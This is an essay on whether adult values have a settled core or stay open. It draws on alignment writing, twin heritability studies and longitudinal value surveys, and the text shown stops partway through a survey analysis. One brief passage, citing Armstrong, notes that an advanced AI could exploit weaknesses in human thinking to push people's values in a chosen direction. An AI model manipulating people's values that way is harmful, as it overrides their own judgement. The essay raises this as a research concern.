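# Whether a Person's Values Have a Stable Core or Stay Underdetermined

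## What it means for a person's values to be settled or open

Adults regularly face questions of value they have never considered, and they usually reach an answer. Philosophers, psychologists and, more recently, artificial intelligence researchers disagree about where these answers come from. One view is that the person's existing values already determine the answer, and thinking it over only reveals it. Another is that much of what an adult values is still open and will depend on the arguments and experiences they encounter later.

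Suppose a colleague asks Ruth, a 44-year-old nurse, whether it would be all right for a healthy woman to have her baby grown in an artificial womb simply because she would rather not be pregnant. Ruth has opinions about hospitals, motherhood, and people who pay their way out of things, but she has none about this. Ten years later, she holds a firm view. Did her values already imply that view when her colleague asked, or could she as easily have come to the opposite view if those ten years had gone differently?

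*The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, an essay on moral reflection, describes both positions. In the first, a person's considered values are "here for me to discover", meaning that at any moment there is a single fact about what they would conclude if they reflected with an open mind. In the second, no such fact exists, and at some point people have to make their values by committing to something. The essay takes a position between the two, but treats the second as truer than most people think.

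Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want, care about this because an AI meant to serve Ruth's values needs a target. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, complain that most approaches assume this target is fixed. If Ruth has no settled values on some matter, an agent trying to maximise her values "wouldn't know what to do", as *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable* puts it.

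### Values, verdicts and histories

A value is what a person treats as worth wanting or doing for its own sake, and it shows in the judgements they would stand by. This excludes things wanted only as a means to something else. In *Premise one*, Ammann (2023) describes someone who likes chocolate and wants a yellow box because they believe it contains some. When they learn that the box is empty, they stop wanting it, but they value chocolate as much as before. Ammann also excludes what people do at gunpoint, since they would not stand by it.

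A verdict is a person's answer to one evaluative question, such as whether A is better than B. Verdicts are easier to work with than values because one can ask for them. Using them also guards against finding stability too easily, since a theorist can respond to any apparent change in someone's values by positing a deeper value that stayed the same. Ammann objects that this move can explain any change and so predicts nothing. In Ammann's example, Garry comes to love poetry, and a theorist could say that he valued pleasure all along and merely found a new source of it. But knowing that Garry seeks pleasure doesn't help predict whether he will take to jazz. Similarly, Ruth may always want people to flourish, but one can't predict from this what she will think of artificial wombs.

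A history is a sequence of arguments and experiences that a person might go through, such as reading a book, quarrelling, falling ill or having a child. The same experiences in a different order make a different history. If the order or choice of experiences changes the values the person ends up with, the result is path dependence. Some histories ruin a person's judgement instead of informing it, so the definitions need the notion of an admissible history, one whose effect on a person's values we accept as legitimate. Brainwashing is not admissible, but deciding exactly which histories are is a hard problem.

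### Four kinds of mess, and plain ignorance

Alignment writers often call human values messy, which conflates several things. In *Defining the ways human values are messy* (2018), Stuart Armstrong distinguished four words he had used in earlier posts.

Values are *contradictory* when a person has firm opinions that conflict, such as believing in both family loyalty and treating everybody alike. They are *underdefined* when the person has no strong opinion and the answer can vary widely with how the question is phrased or how the person categorizes the issue. New technologies produce many such cases, because people have to apply old values to them by analogy. Values are *changeable* in that they shift, often predictably, with social pressure, a new role in life or new information. Armstrong suspects that people fail to notice most of these shifts in themselves. Values are *manipulable* in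 that a capable human, or potentially an advanced AI, could exploit weaknesses in human thinking to push them in a chosen direction. Armstrong counts this as a subset of changeable, with a different emphasis. He also concedes that there is no sharp boundary between underdefined and contradictory values, since an underdefined matter turns into a contradiction as two vague leanings become firmer.

All four differ from a much more ordinary condition, in which a person's value is settled but they have not worked out what it is or what it implies. The standard example comes from *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), an early proposal for what a very powerful AI should aim at. Fred wants a diamond, which is in one of two boxes. He guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but it is in box B. In a clear sense, Fred wants box B and just doesn't know that the diamond is there.

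*We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* argues that the same holds for values themselves. People say things like "I thought I wanted X, but then I tried it", which sounds like a correction to a belief. In the essay's example, a diner tries escamoles, a Mexican dish, and enjoys them. The diner then recoils on hearing that they are ant larvae, and later hears that they are healthy. After some thought, the diner attributes part of the disgust to an automatic aversion to insects and discounts that part. On this account, feelings of reward and disgust are evidence about one's values, as a thermometer reading is evidence about the temperature, and people revise their estimate as the evidence comes in.

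A commenter on Armstrong's essay, zulupineapple, raised a similar objection. If people could live for a while in the world where they chose A and then in the world where they chose B, the commenter argued, their preference would become much firmer and much harder to manipulate. On this view, people's preferences seem messy mostly because people are bad at predicting consequences.

This may well be right about many cases, including the escamoles. But as a general account it relies heavily on how people describe themselves, which is weak evidence here. Whether Ruth ends up for or against artificial wombs after ten years, she will probably say that she now sees what she really thought. Ammann describes the underlying difference in terms of where the uncertainty lies. It may lie in an observer, who does not know a value that the person already has, or in the person, whose present inclinations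 could still develop in more than one way.

### A simple frame

Let *s* be everything about Ruth now that affects how she judges, namely her beliefs, attachments, temperament and memories. Let *h* be a history she might go through from here, and *q* an evaluative question. Write *V*(*s*, *h*, *q*) for the verdict she would give on *q* after *h*. Her verdict on *q* belongs to her stable core if it is the same for every admissible *h* still open to her. If two admissible histories lead to different verdicts, her values leave *q* underdetermined.

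Suppose Ruth has only four possible histories, all admissible, and someone asks her three questions at the end of each. The answers below are invented.

| Ruth's next ten years | Is it wrong to hurt an animal for fun? | Should a nurse tell a dying patient the truth when a kind lie would calm him? | Is an artificial womb all right for a woman who would rather not be pregnant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| She moves to a ward for premature babies | Yes | Yes | Yes |
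| She spends her evenings reading and arguing about pregnancy and women's work | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| She looks after her father through dementia | Yes | No | No |
| She emigrates and joins a close-knit parish | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Largest number of histories in agreement** | **4 of 4** | **3 of 4** | **2 of 4** |

Only the verdict about animals is in the stable core. Truth-telling falls outside it because, in one admissible history, she spends years soothing a frightened man with small lies and turns against truth-telling. But treating truth-telling and artificial wombs as equally open would be odd, so *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* places under-defined values on a spectrum.

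The "3 of 4" is a count of histories, not a probability. If Ruth's father is already ill, the third row is far more likely than the others, and the best forecast of her verdict on truth-telling is the minority one. Calculating a probability would require a weight for each history, and the definition of the core does not include weights. Excluding the third row because its verdict is odd would enlarge the core by stipulation, so the grounds for calling a history inadmissible must be independent of the verdict it leads to.

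The histories "still open to her" are those that remain possible for Ruth at forty-four, not all those that were possible when she was born. As she ages, fewer histories remain, and her core can grow for that reason alone. A woman with a week to live may have a very large core without having become surer of anything.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a formal model similar to this frame. In the model, a person has a "cognitive state", made up of preferences, beliefs and emotions, that can change as an AI acts. A situation is normatively ambiguous when no single course of action for the AI is best by the standards of every cognitive state the person could reach. This is close to the idea of a stable core, but the model counts every reachable state, including those that result from bad influence, whereas the core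 counts only verdicts at the end of admissible histories.

A person can be settled on some parts of an unfamiliar subject and open on others. Yudkowsky imagines Fred as a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, and asks what code Fred would want a benevolent AI to have. Fred would need years of education before he could answer, and possible Freds with different histories would probably write different AIs. But today's Fred would not want an AI that turned the solar system into paperclips, even though he may not know what a paperclip or a solar system is.

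Ammann argues that people have limited minds and cannot picture in advance everything they will meet. They therefore sometimes face situations on which they have no stance, and they can acquire one only if their values change. This argument shows that Ruth had no stance on artificial wombs at lunch, but not that her verdict was open. Fred had no stance on paperclips either, yet every version of Fred would reject that outcome. Showing that a verdict is open also requires two admissible histories that end in different verdicts.

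### Change without openness, and openness without change

A person's values can change and still be settled, if they are bound to change in one particular way. Kanwal and Tran cite research linking later adulthood with a growing concern for emotional balance and close relationships. Suppose Ruth would undergo this shift in all four of her histories. Her present verdicts would then be a poor guide to her later ones, but the later ones would already be settled. Ammann makes the same distinction in different terms, calling such cases the unfolding of a latent value and keeping "value change" for what could have gone another way.

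A value can also stay the same for years and still be open. If Ruth in fact moves to the ward for premature babies, she will believe at both forty-four and fifty-four that dying patients should be told the truth, and a researcher who interviewed her every year would record a stable value. The value would still be open, because caring for her father would have overturned it.

Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. Her preference has clearly changed, but the change doesn't show whether it was underdetermined, because she might have gone back to fast food whatever happened in between.

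Predictable values can also be mistaken for settled ones. *Choosing for Changing Selves I* describes people who were fairly indifferent to having a child but who, once the child arrives, value it above almost everything else. One could forecast this change with some confidence, and forecast with similar confidence that the same people would have stayed indifferent if they had remained childless. Even if both forecasts are good, the person's values are still underdetermined, because their present values need not determine whether they have a child. A strict determinist may reply that the state of the whole world determines this, so there is a fact about what the person will value. That is true, but the fact depends on everything that will happen to the person as well as on the person, and the dispute is over how much the person alone settles.

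### One life, one history

Nobody can fill in the table for a real Ruth, because she will live only one row of it. Asking her again ten years later would not fill in a second row, since she would be starting from a different state.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) is a mathematical paper on artificial agents that learn what to aim for while they are already acting. It gives the example of a child who is torn between becoming a banker and becoming a doctor, and who will adopt whichever career the first parent they ask recommends. Choosing whether to ask the mother or the father amounts to choosing between two histories.

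If the parents agree, it makes no difference whom the child asks, because the answer was settled beforehand and the child discovers it. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child picks a career by picking a parent, and the procedure is "not really a 'learning' process at all". A child who has asked only the mother and heard "banker" cannot tell whether the answer was already settled or whether they determined it by choosing whom to ask.

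Armstrong and colleagues add a version that should worry anyone who studies values by comparing groups. Suppose all four combinations of parental opinion are equally likely, so asking either parent gives an even chance of "banker". If a thousand children ask their mothers and a thousand ask their fathers, about half of each group will become bankers, and comparing the groups will show no effect of whom they asked. Yet the parents disagree in half of the families, so about half of the children would have had the other career if they had asked the other parent, but these differences cancel out in the average.

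Every test of a real person's stable core therefore samples the table indirectly. A researcher can study other people who resemble Ruth, ask Ruth the same question twice within a week, or give an argument to some people at random and withhold it from the rest. Each method fills a missing row with a substitute, such as another person's life or a very short stretch of Ruth's own. One convincing case of two admissible histories leading the same person to opposite verdicts is enough to remove a question from the core, but agreement across a hundred sampled histories doesn't show that the next one would agree.

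## Separate what was open at birth from what is still open

If Ruth had grown up in another country or religion, she would probably disagree with her present self about a good deal. Her values could have turned out differently, but it doesn't follow that they are still open. This distinction matters because much of the evidence people bring to this subject is about what was open at birth.

### Two claims

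Let *s*₀ be Ruth at birth and *s*, as before, Ruth at forty-four. Her values were open at birth if, on some question *q*, two admissible histories starting from *s*₀ lead to different adult verdicts. They are still open at forty-four if the same is true of two admissible histories starting from *s*.

If the adult claim is true, so is the birth claim, provided the person's life so far was admissible. Ruth ends up against artificial wombs if she looks after her father, and in favour if she works with premature babies. Both futures follow the same life up to forty-four, so the newborn Ruth also had two histories with opposite endings. But if she had spent her childhood in a cult that brainwashed her, we could infer nothing from her present openness about where the newborn's admissible histories would have led.

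A value that was open at birth may no longer be open. Suppose Ruth, as a newborn, could have grown up among hunters or among vegetarians. She would have come to think hunting for sport is fine if she grew up among hunters and wrong if she grew up among vegetarians, and in either case nothing after the age of twenty would have changed her mind. Her view of hunting was open at birth but settled by twenty. Similarly, a baby can acquire any language as its first, but an adult cannot change which language that was.

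Proof that a verdict was open at birth doesn't show whether it is still open in the adult, so the two claims need different evidence. Proof that it was fixed at birth would settle the question for the adult too.

### What twin studies find

Twin studies are the main evidence on how much people's values depend on what they were born with. They compare identical twins, who have nearly the same genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genetic variation. If a shared home makes both kinds of twin equally alike, any extra resemblance between identical twins must come from genes. Doubling that extra resemblance gives a rough estimate of heritability, the share of a population's variation in a trait that is associated with genetic differences.

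Schermer, Feather and colleagues (2008), in *Phenotypic, Genetic, and Environmental Properties of the Portrait Values Questionnaire*, asked 690 Australian twins aged 18 to 33 how closely they resembled various imaginary people, such as someone who likes doing things in their own original way. The answers were used to score each twin on ten broad values. On tradition, identical twins correlated at 0.52 and fraternal twins at 0.34. Doubling the difference gives a heritability of 36%, and the researchers' fuller model gave 38%. Identical twins' scores fell 0.48 short of a perfect correlation, so 48% of the variation reflects measurement error and experiences that only one twin had. The remaining 16% or so reflects the shared home.

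The estimates for the ten values ranged from zero for achievement to 38% for conformity, but they are very imprecise. The 95% interval for tradition, for example, ran from 1% to 62%. The doubling rule also fails for conformity. Identical twins correlated at 0.44 and fraternal twins at zero, so doubling the difference gives 88%. That is impossible, because people with the same genes correlated at only 0.44. Chance in a small sample may explain this, or genes may act in combinations that fraternal twins rarely share.

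Twito and Knafo-Noam's review *Beyond culture and the family* (2020) covered all the twin studies of values published by then. The statistically significant heritability estimates ranged from 24.5% to 85.7%, excluding weaker estimates such as many of those from Australia. The shared home generally mattered less than genes, and experiences that twins did not share contributed to every value.

Genes already account for some of the differences in children's values by age seven. In *Values in Middle Childhood*, Uzefovsky, Döring and Knafo-Noam (2015) asked 174 pairs of seven-year-old Israeli twins to sort cartoon stickers by how important the pictured activity was to them. Heritability was 29% for concern for others, 47% for power and achievement, and 31% for tradition, conformity and security. They found no genetic contribution to openness to change.

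A newer study by Bates covered moral views that are closer to verdicts. According to PsyPost's *Twin study uncovers heritable roots of moral thinking*, Bates analysed answers from 439 identical and 627 fraternal twins in Australia. Heritability was 58% for the belief that one should promote everyone's well-being impartially, and 42% for willingness to harm some people for a greater good.

Critics of twin studies often object that people treat identical twins more alike than fraternal ones, which would inflate the heritability estimates. Researchers have tested this by studying twins whose parents were wrong about which kind they were, and the method held up reasonably well, though the exact percentages are still not very reliable.

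On the whole, this evidence supports the claim that a person's values are open at birth. Identical twins start with nearly the same genes and usually grow up in the same home, yet they end up differing considerably in how much they value tradition. Measurement error and chance in brain development explain some of the gap, but the twins' different experiences probably explain some of it too.

### Why 40% heritable does not mean 40% fixed

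Heritability describes differences between people, so a heritability of 40% does not mean that two fifths of Ruth's values are fixed and the rest are open.

Suppose a survey scores everyone in a town on how much they value tradition. The scores have a variance of 100, so the standard deviation is 10 points. Genetic differences account for 40 of the 100 and differences in experience for the other 60, so the heritability is 40%.

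These figures fit a town where experience changes people's scores only before the age of eighteen, after which the scores stay fixed. They fit equally well a town where the part due to experience is redrawn every year, depending on what happened to each person that year. A single survey would find 40% in either town. In the first town, a woman of forty-four will give the same answers at fifty-four. In the second, her score typically changes by about 11 points from one year to the next (the square root of 60 + 60), which is more than the standard deviation of the whole town.

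A value can be 100% heritable and still be open to change. Suppose everyone in a town has had the same experiences, so genes account for all the differences between them. A preacher then arrives and raises everyone's score on a measure of that value by 20 points. The differences between people stay the same, so heritability is still 100%, but everyone has changed, and nobody would have if the preacher had gone to the next town.

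A trait can also be quite fixed and have almost no heritability. In *Heritability*, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, gives the example of how many arms a person has. Genes cause people to have two arms, but most of the variation comes from accidents, so heritability is low. Byrnes also points out that a heritability figure applies only to a particular population at a particular time. If aliens killed half of all Americans at random, the heritability of lifespan in the United States would drop, even though nobody's genes had changed. The behaviour geneticist Eric Turkheimer likewise warns against treating heritability as a biological constant in *Missing Heritability Revisited*.

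### Shard theory and Miller's objection

Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner developed with AI alignment in mind, tries to explain how people come to have values, which twin studies don't. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short account from CHAI, the Berkeley research centre where Turner worked, gives the example of telling a joke to a friend. When the friend smiles, the joke-teller's reward system responds, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the reward, such as the decision to see the friend or to tell the joke. After enough such events the person has a "shard", an influence on decisions that becomes active in situations like those that formed it. On this theory, genes supply fairly crude reward circuitry, and a person's values develop from what it happens to reward.

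Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, objected that this comes too close to treating the mind as a blank slate. Behaviour geneticists have found some heritability in practically every value they can measure reliably, including political and religious ones, and usually little effect of the family home. Miller also argued that if genes set up a few simple rewards before birth and experience determined the rest, heritability should fall as people grow up. The heritability of intelligence instead rises from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood. There is a little evidence of the same pattern for values. Uzefovsky and colleagues cite a study in which the heritability of religious values rose from 29% in adolescence to 41% in young adulthood.

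Pope and Turner replied that they had never meant to deny any of this. They themselves guessed that genes explain about half the variation in values, and their theory was about how genes do so.

Byrnes, whose picture of the brain had strongly influenced shard theory, went further in *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, arguing that learning from reward is a reason to expect heritable values. People inherit different reward functions, so they find different things pleasant or unpleasant, and over the years they settle into ways of thinking and living that suit them. A child who would warm to authoritarian politics can't become an authoritarian before hearing the case for it. By adulthood they have probably heard it, so the inherited difference shows.

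Byrnes also has an explanation for the weak influence of parents. A child who enjoys defiant thoughts may get that small reward 3,000 times a day, always at the right moment. A parent's praise comes a few times a day, often for the wrong thing, and the child may not like it.

I find this reply convincing as far as it goes.

Inherited differences can work through learning, so Miller's evidence does not refute a theory of learned values. How much detail people inherit is still in dispute. Miller thinks evolution gave people many specific motives. Byrnes guesses that describing the inborn reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of code, and that describing everything an adult likes would take millions or billions.

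We can't tell from either answer whether Ruth's values are settled at forty-four. Byrnes also complains that shard theorists use "values" for what he would call "desires". A fondness for chocolate or for a friend's company is a desire in this sense, and Ruth's verdict on artificial wombs could go against many of her desires.

### What keeps values open and what closes them

Openness at birth lasts into adulthood only if experience can still change a person. Byrnes thinks it usually can. Some things do become fixed in childhood, such as regional accents and certain phobias. But the effects of parenting style tend to fade once children grow up, and populations change their minds, as Americans did about gay marriage.

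On Byrnes's account, lifelong learning often settles a person's values. He compares a long life to shaking a jar. People move house, change jobs and fall in love, and in doing so they try many ways of living and keep the ones that suit them. If Ruth's reward function stays the same and she tries enough things, very different histories could lead her to the same values, so where she ends up would be settled even while her values kept changing for years.

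This works only for things she will try. By adulthood, Byrnes says, people have about 200,000 hours of experience and have certainly tried being dishonest or vain, so they know whether it appeals to them. But someone can easily go a whole life without discovering needlework, or Churubusco, a tiny town in Indiana where they would have loved to live. Artificial wombs also seem like something a person could go a whole life without trying. A commenter on Byrnes's earlier essay adds that there are so many ways to live that moving from one region of them to another may take more than a lifetime. When life is too short to try the alternatives, the result depends on which ones a person happens to encounter.

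Early choices can also become hard to change. Byrnes cites Hatemi and McDermott (2012), who found that the environment siblings share strongly affects which political party they identify with, but not how liberal or conservative they are overall. Eaves and colleagues (1990) found a similarly strong effect on religious affiliation. People often join a group in childhood and never leave it. The commenter suspects that early experience may fix a person's sense of identity in the same way.

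But a person who never gives up a view may still be able to. Suppose Ruth has been a union member since she was twenty. Her loyalty may have become so much a part of her that no argument against unions can change her mind, in which case it belongs to her stable core. Or her job, marriage and friends may keep her from ever hearing a good argument against unions. Then the histories that would change her mind are unlikely but still open to her, so her verdict remains underdetermined. Habit and commitment often work in this second way, and the two cases look the same from outside.

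Evidence that the environment changes people needs similar care. Rasmussen, Weinschenk and colleagues (2024), in *Genetic and environmental influences on the stability of political attitudes*, surveyed 2,471 twins three times over ten years. Genes and environment both helped to explain why people's ideology stayed stable, but only environment explained why it changed. For views on social issues, the environment that twins share explained the change. New events may still have been changing both twins' views, or their common upbringing may have had a delayed effect. If it was their upbringing, the cause of the change was already in place when the study began.

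### The argument from Rome

The ancient Romans kept slaves and watched gladiators kill each other for entertainment. People in Rome today find both appalling. It is natural to conclude that human values are open, and that a Roman who had made his values permanent would have come to regret it.

This is a good argument about newborns. A baby born in Rome two thousand years ago presumably inherited much the same nature as one born there now, but the two would grow up to hold opposite views on slavery.

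The change in views on slavery since Roman times shows very little about any adult Roman, because nobody lived through it. A population can reverse its view without anyone changing their mind. Suppose that 90% of adults approve of slavery, that nobody changes their view after the age of twenty, and that the share who approve is 10 percentage points lower in each new generation. Eight generations later, only 10% approve. Conquest can change a population's values even faster. A century after one country conquers another, the descendants of the conquered may share the conquerors' values, but this doesn't show what their great-grandparents would have concluded if left to think.

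A Roman landowner might have owned slaves and seen nothing wrong with it. Perhaps any honest reflection would have turned him against slavery, so that he was already settled against it without knowing. Perhaps he would have defended it whatever he heard. Or perhaps a year as a captive of pirates would have turned him against it, while a year of managing his estate would have confirmed him in it. Rome's later history is compatible with all three possibilities, so where careful reflection would have led him is a separate question.

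Changes within one lifetime are better evidence, since many of the same people are there before and after. American opinion on gay marriage shifted too fast for generational replacement to explain all of it, so many individuals must have changed their minds. But they mostly moved in the same direction after living through much the same events. We would also expect this if their values had favoured gay marriage all along and they had only needed to get to know some gay couples.

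## Measure how far values hold over the years

To measure how much adults' values change, researchers have to question the same people more than once. If they only compare today's 25-year-olds with today's 65-year-olds, any difference could come from ageing or from having grown up in different times. Several teams have followed the same adults over periods ranging from two to twenty-six years.

### How researchers measure values

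Most of these teams use a scheme by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. It lists ten broad values: universalism (concern for all people and for nature), benevolence (care for the people one is close to), tradition, conformity, security, power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation and self-direction. Schwartz placed them in a circle, with compatible values near each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. Someone who cares a lot about power, for instance, tends to care less about universalism. A later version divides the ten into about twenty narrower values, so wanting wealth and wanting control over people count separately.

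The simplest method is to ask people to rate values. In Schwartz's own survey, people score 57 terms from −1 (goes against their values) to 7 (hardly anything matters more to them). Because people rate almost everything as important, researchers usually subtract each person's average rating from each of that person's answers. The result shows how much each value matters to that person compared with the others.

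In another method, called best-worst choice, participants compare values directly. They see five values at a time and pick the most and least important, so they can't call them all important.

### Rank, average and individual change

Suppose Ruth and two colleagues, Sam and Ada, rate the importance of tradition at 3, 5 and 7 out of 10. Two years later they rate it at 5, 7 and 9. The average has risen by two points, but Ruth is still lowest and Ada still highest. Rank-order stability is how well people keep their places relative to one another, and researchers usually express it as a correlation. Here the correlation is 1, the highest possible, although all three ratings have risen.

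Now suppose the later ratings are 7, 5 and 3. The average is the same, but Ruth and Ada have swapped places and the correlation is −1. A researcher who looked only at the average would miss this change.

Neither figure shows how much a particular person's values have changed. To measure that, researchers can compare each person's ranking of values by importance with the same person's ranking years later. They can also fit a separate trend line to each person's scores.

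These measures provide different evidence about whether values are underdetermined. A shift in the average, such as the growing concern for close relationships in later life, might have happened whatever people experienced. If people who started out with similar values move apart, different experiences may have led them to different values. This is only indirect evidence, though, because those people differed in other ways from the start.

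### Two years in Australia

Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, measured twenty values in 2,875 Australian adults, aged 54 on average, in 2017 and again in 2019. Participants made best-worst choices from 21 sets of five values. Each value appeared in five sets and appeared with every other value once.

The correlation between the two years averaged 0.55, ranging from 0.42 for "face" (protecting one's public image) to 0.75 for the welfare of animals. Personality traits such as sociability were steadier, averaging 0.75.

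An ordinary correlation gives a single figure for the whole group. Lake and colleagues also used quantile correlation to estimate stability at different levels of importance. The 20th percentile represents people who care less about a value than most people do, and the 80th represents people who care more.

| Value | Whole group | 20th percentile | 50th percentile | 80th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
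| Power over resources | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.92 |
| Tradition | 0.66 | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Protecting nature | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Welfare of animals | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Personal security | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Security of society | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Benevolence: caring | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Benevolence: being dependable | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.50 |

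For most of the twenty values, stability rose steeply with importance. Values at the 80th percentile of importance had an average stability of 0.77, about the same as personality traits, which showed no such rise. Lake and colleagues suggest that people act more often on values they care about, and that each act strengthens the value. A value that matters little to someone rarely guides what they do, so circumstances or a passing mood can shift it more easily.

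The two benevolence values and the two security values are exceptions. Caring for others was no steadier in people who rated it highly than in people who rated it low, and the security of society was only slightly steadier. These four were also the most important values in the sample overall. Lake and colleagues think social norms may be responsible, because nearly everyone has to act considerately and carefully, so acting that way does little to strengthen a personal value. We therefore can't assume that Ruth's kindness is especially stable just because it ranks near the top of her list.

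One objection is that people may answer more carefully about the values they care about. Their scores for unimportant values would then be noisier and look less stable, even if the values themselves hadn't changed. Lake and colleagues reply that best-worst choice should be noisiest in the middle of the scale, for values people seldom pick as either best or worst. Stability should then dip in the middle, but it mostly rises with a value's importance. If people knew only their top few values and answered inconsistently about the rest, stability should be high at the top and uniformly low elsewhere, but it declines more gradually. Noise also doesn't explain why benevolence and security behave differently.

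This reply is reasonable, but the scoring raises another problem. A value's score is the square root of the ratio of "most important" choices to "least important" ones, and runs from 0.25 to 4. A value that someone picks equally often as best and worst scores 1, so the scale covers 0.75 points below that midpoint and 3 points above it. Stretching the top of a scale can raise quantile correlations there, even if people keep their rank equally well at every level. Lake and colleagues found a similar pattern in a check that included ordinary rating scales, but that check compared neighbouring values, and scores from one type of scale with scores from another. Important values are probably steadier than unimportant ones, but the gap between 0.25 and 0.92 may exaggerate the difference.

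Fewer than four in ten of the 7,453 people who answered in 2017 were still in the sample in 2019. Those who stayed were older and cared more about security and rules, and less about excitement and achievement. If the lives and values of those who dropped out were changing most, the true correlations are lower than those reported.

### Correcting for noisy answers

A correlation of 0.55 understates how stable people's values are, because it treats every careless or moody answer as a change. Answers can differ even from one day to the next. The standard correction uses a measure's reliability, which is the correlation one would get between two measurements if nothing real had changed in between. If both measurements have the same reliability, then

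true correlation = observed correlation ÷ reliability.

*Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* (Smallenbroek and Stanciu, 2024) cites earlier research in which people's answers to value questions correlated at 0.75 on average when they were asked again six weeks later. If few people's values really change in six weeks, and the Australian measure is equally reliable, the corrected correlation is 0.55 ÷ 0.75, or about 0.73.

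This is easier to picture as a number of people. Take everyone who cares about tradition more than the median person does, and ask how many will still be above the median two years later. If scores follow a bivariate normal distribution (a bell curve at each date, with a straight-line relation between the two), the share of people who stay on the same side of the median is

½ + arcsin(*r*) ÷ π,

where *r* is the correlation and the arcsine is in radians. For *r* = 0.73 this gives about 76%. If people's places were reshuffled completely, 50% would stay on the same side by luck.

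So about 24 people in 100 would cross the median within two years. Many of them would have started close to it and moved only slightly. Someone who started one standard deviation above the average, higher than about 84% of people, would have about a 14% chance of being below the median two years later.

These results depend heavily on the assumed reliability. With a reliability of 0.9, the corrected correlation would be 0.61 and 71% would stay on the same side. With a reliability of 0.6, the figures would be 0.92 and 87%.

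### Longer spans in the Netherlands and Germany

A longer study can help separate noise from real change, because noise doesn't accumulate. Ticking the wrong box in 2009 doesn't make someone's answer in 2020 any less accurate. Real changes can build on one another, so the correlation between people's first answers and their later ones should keep falling as the years pass.

Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, followed 1,599 Dutch people who rated their values seven times between 2008 and 2020. The rank-order correlation averaged about 0.54 over one year and was 0.44 over all twelve, a drop of less than a fifth.

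If lasting change explained the whole gap between 0.54 and a perfect correlation, the twelve-year correlation would have been about 0.02, the product of the correlations for the six intervals between surveys. Most of the difference between one survey and the next must therefore have been noise or temporary fluctuation. If values drift at a steady rate and the noise stays about the same, the true twelve-year correlation is roughly 0.8. That is higher than the two-year estimate for Australia, which suggests that a reliability of 0.75 may be too high for these surveys.

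Individuals varied much more than this average suggests. Leijen and colleagues compared each person's ranking of nine values in 2008 with their ranking in 2020. The median correlation was 0.70, but a quarter of the participants were below 0.47, and at least one had almost exactly reversed their list. The correlation averaged 0.64 for people born between 1946 and 1964, and 0.48 for the youngest generation, born between 1980 and 1992.

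The youngest generation also had the largest average changes. They came to care more about benevolence, universalism, self-direction and security, and less about power and stimulation. The importance they gave to stimulation fell by about half a point on a seven-point scale over the twelve years, while it hardly changed in the oldest generation. However, the youngest group had only 106 people, and the whole sample included only the original participants who had answered every survey, about a quarter of them.

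Average changes in Germany were also modest. Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023) used two long-running studies in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* One followed 242 highly educated peace activists and sympathisers from 1999 to 2017, from about age 28 to 46. Correlations between consecutive surveys, three and a half years apart, ranged from 0.48 to 0.69. Conservation, which combines security, conformity and tradition, rose from 4.67 to 5.16 on a nine-point scale. Openness to change dipped slightly in their thirties, then returned to exactly its starting level.

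The activists' average score for conservation, or how much they cared about order and tradition, rose by about 0.11 points every four years. Individual trends had a standard deviation of about 0.17 points. If those trends follow a bell curve, roughly a quarter of the activists came to care less about order and tradition.

The other study covered 7,833 people from the general population between 1990 and 2016, starting at an average age of 21. Correlations between surveys ranged from 0.32 to 0.72 and were generally higher at later ages. On a four-point scale, conservation rose by about 0.4 points and openness to change fell by about 0.4, mostly between the mid-twenties and mid-thirties. The study measured conservation only with questions about having a happy partnership and having children, so the rise doesn't show that people became more attached to tradition. Only 22% of participants provided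 answers spanning the whole period.

Smallenbroek and colleagues conclude that values keep developing throughout adulthood. They point out that about 45% of the variation in the activists' scores came from differences among the same person's answers, and the rest came from differences between people. Smallenbroek and Stanciu similarly found that about half the variation was within people in a larger Dutch sample of 10,860 adults over eleven years.

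But the variation within people includes noise. In the larger Dutch sample, differences in how individuals trended over the years accounted for only about 1% to 2% of the total variation. Even universalism, the value with the fastest average change, rose by 0.021 standard deviations a year, or less than a quarter of a standard deviation over the whole study. Some of the remaining variation may be real change that didn't follow a straight line, such as a sudden shift after a divorce. But the data are also consistent with most people having fairly settled values and answering the questions somewhat inconsistently.

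### Lasting changes and passing ones

A third survey can distinguish a lasting change from a passing one. Suppose someone answers "no" to a question in 2008 and "yes" in 2010. If they have really changed their mind, they will probably say "yes" again in 2012. If their answers only vary around a settled tendency, the 2012 answer is as likely to match the first as the second.

*Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) applied this idea to 183 items in the General Social Survey, a large survey of American adults. Each participant answered three times over four years. Most items were opinions about particular questions, so they are closer to verdicts than Schwartz's broad values are.

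One question was whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion if she became pregnant as a result of rape. Of the 2,259 people who answered all three times, 257 gave a different answer the second time. If none of them had really changed their mind, about 129 would have repeated the new answer the third time by chance. In fact 147 did, which is 18 more.

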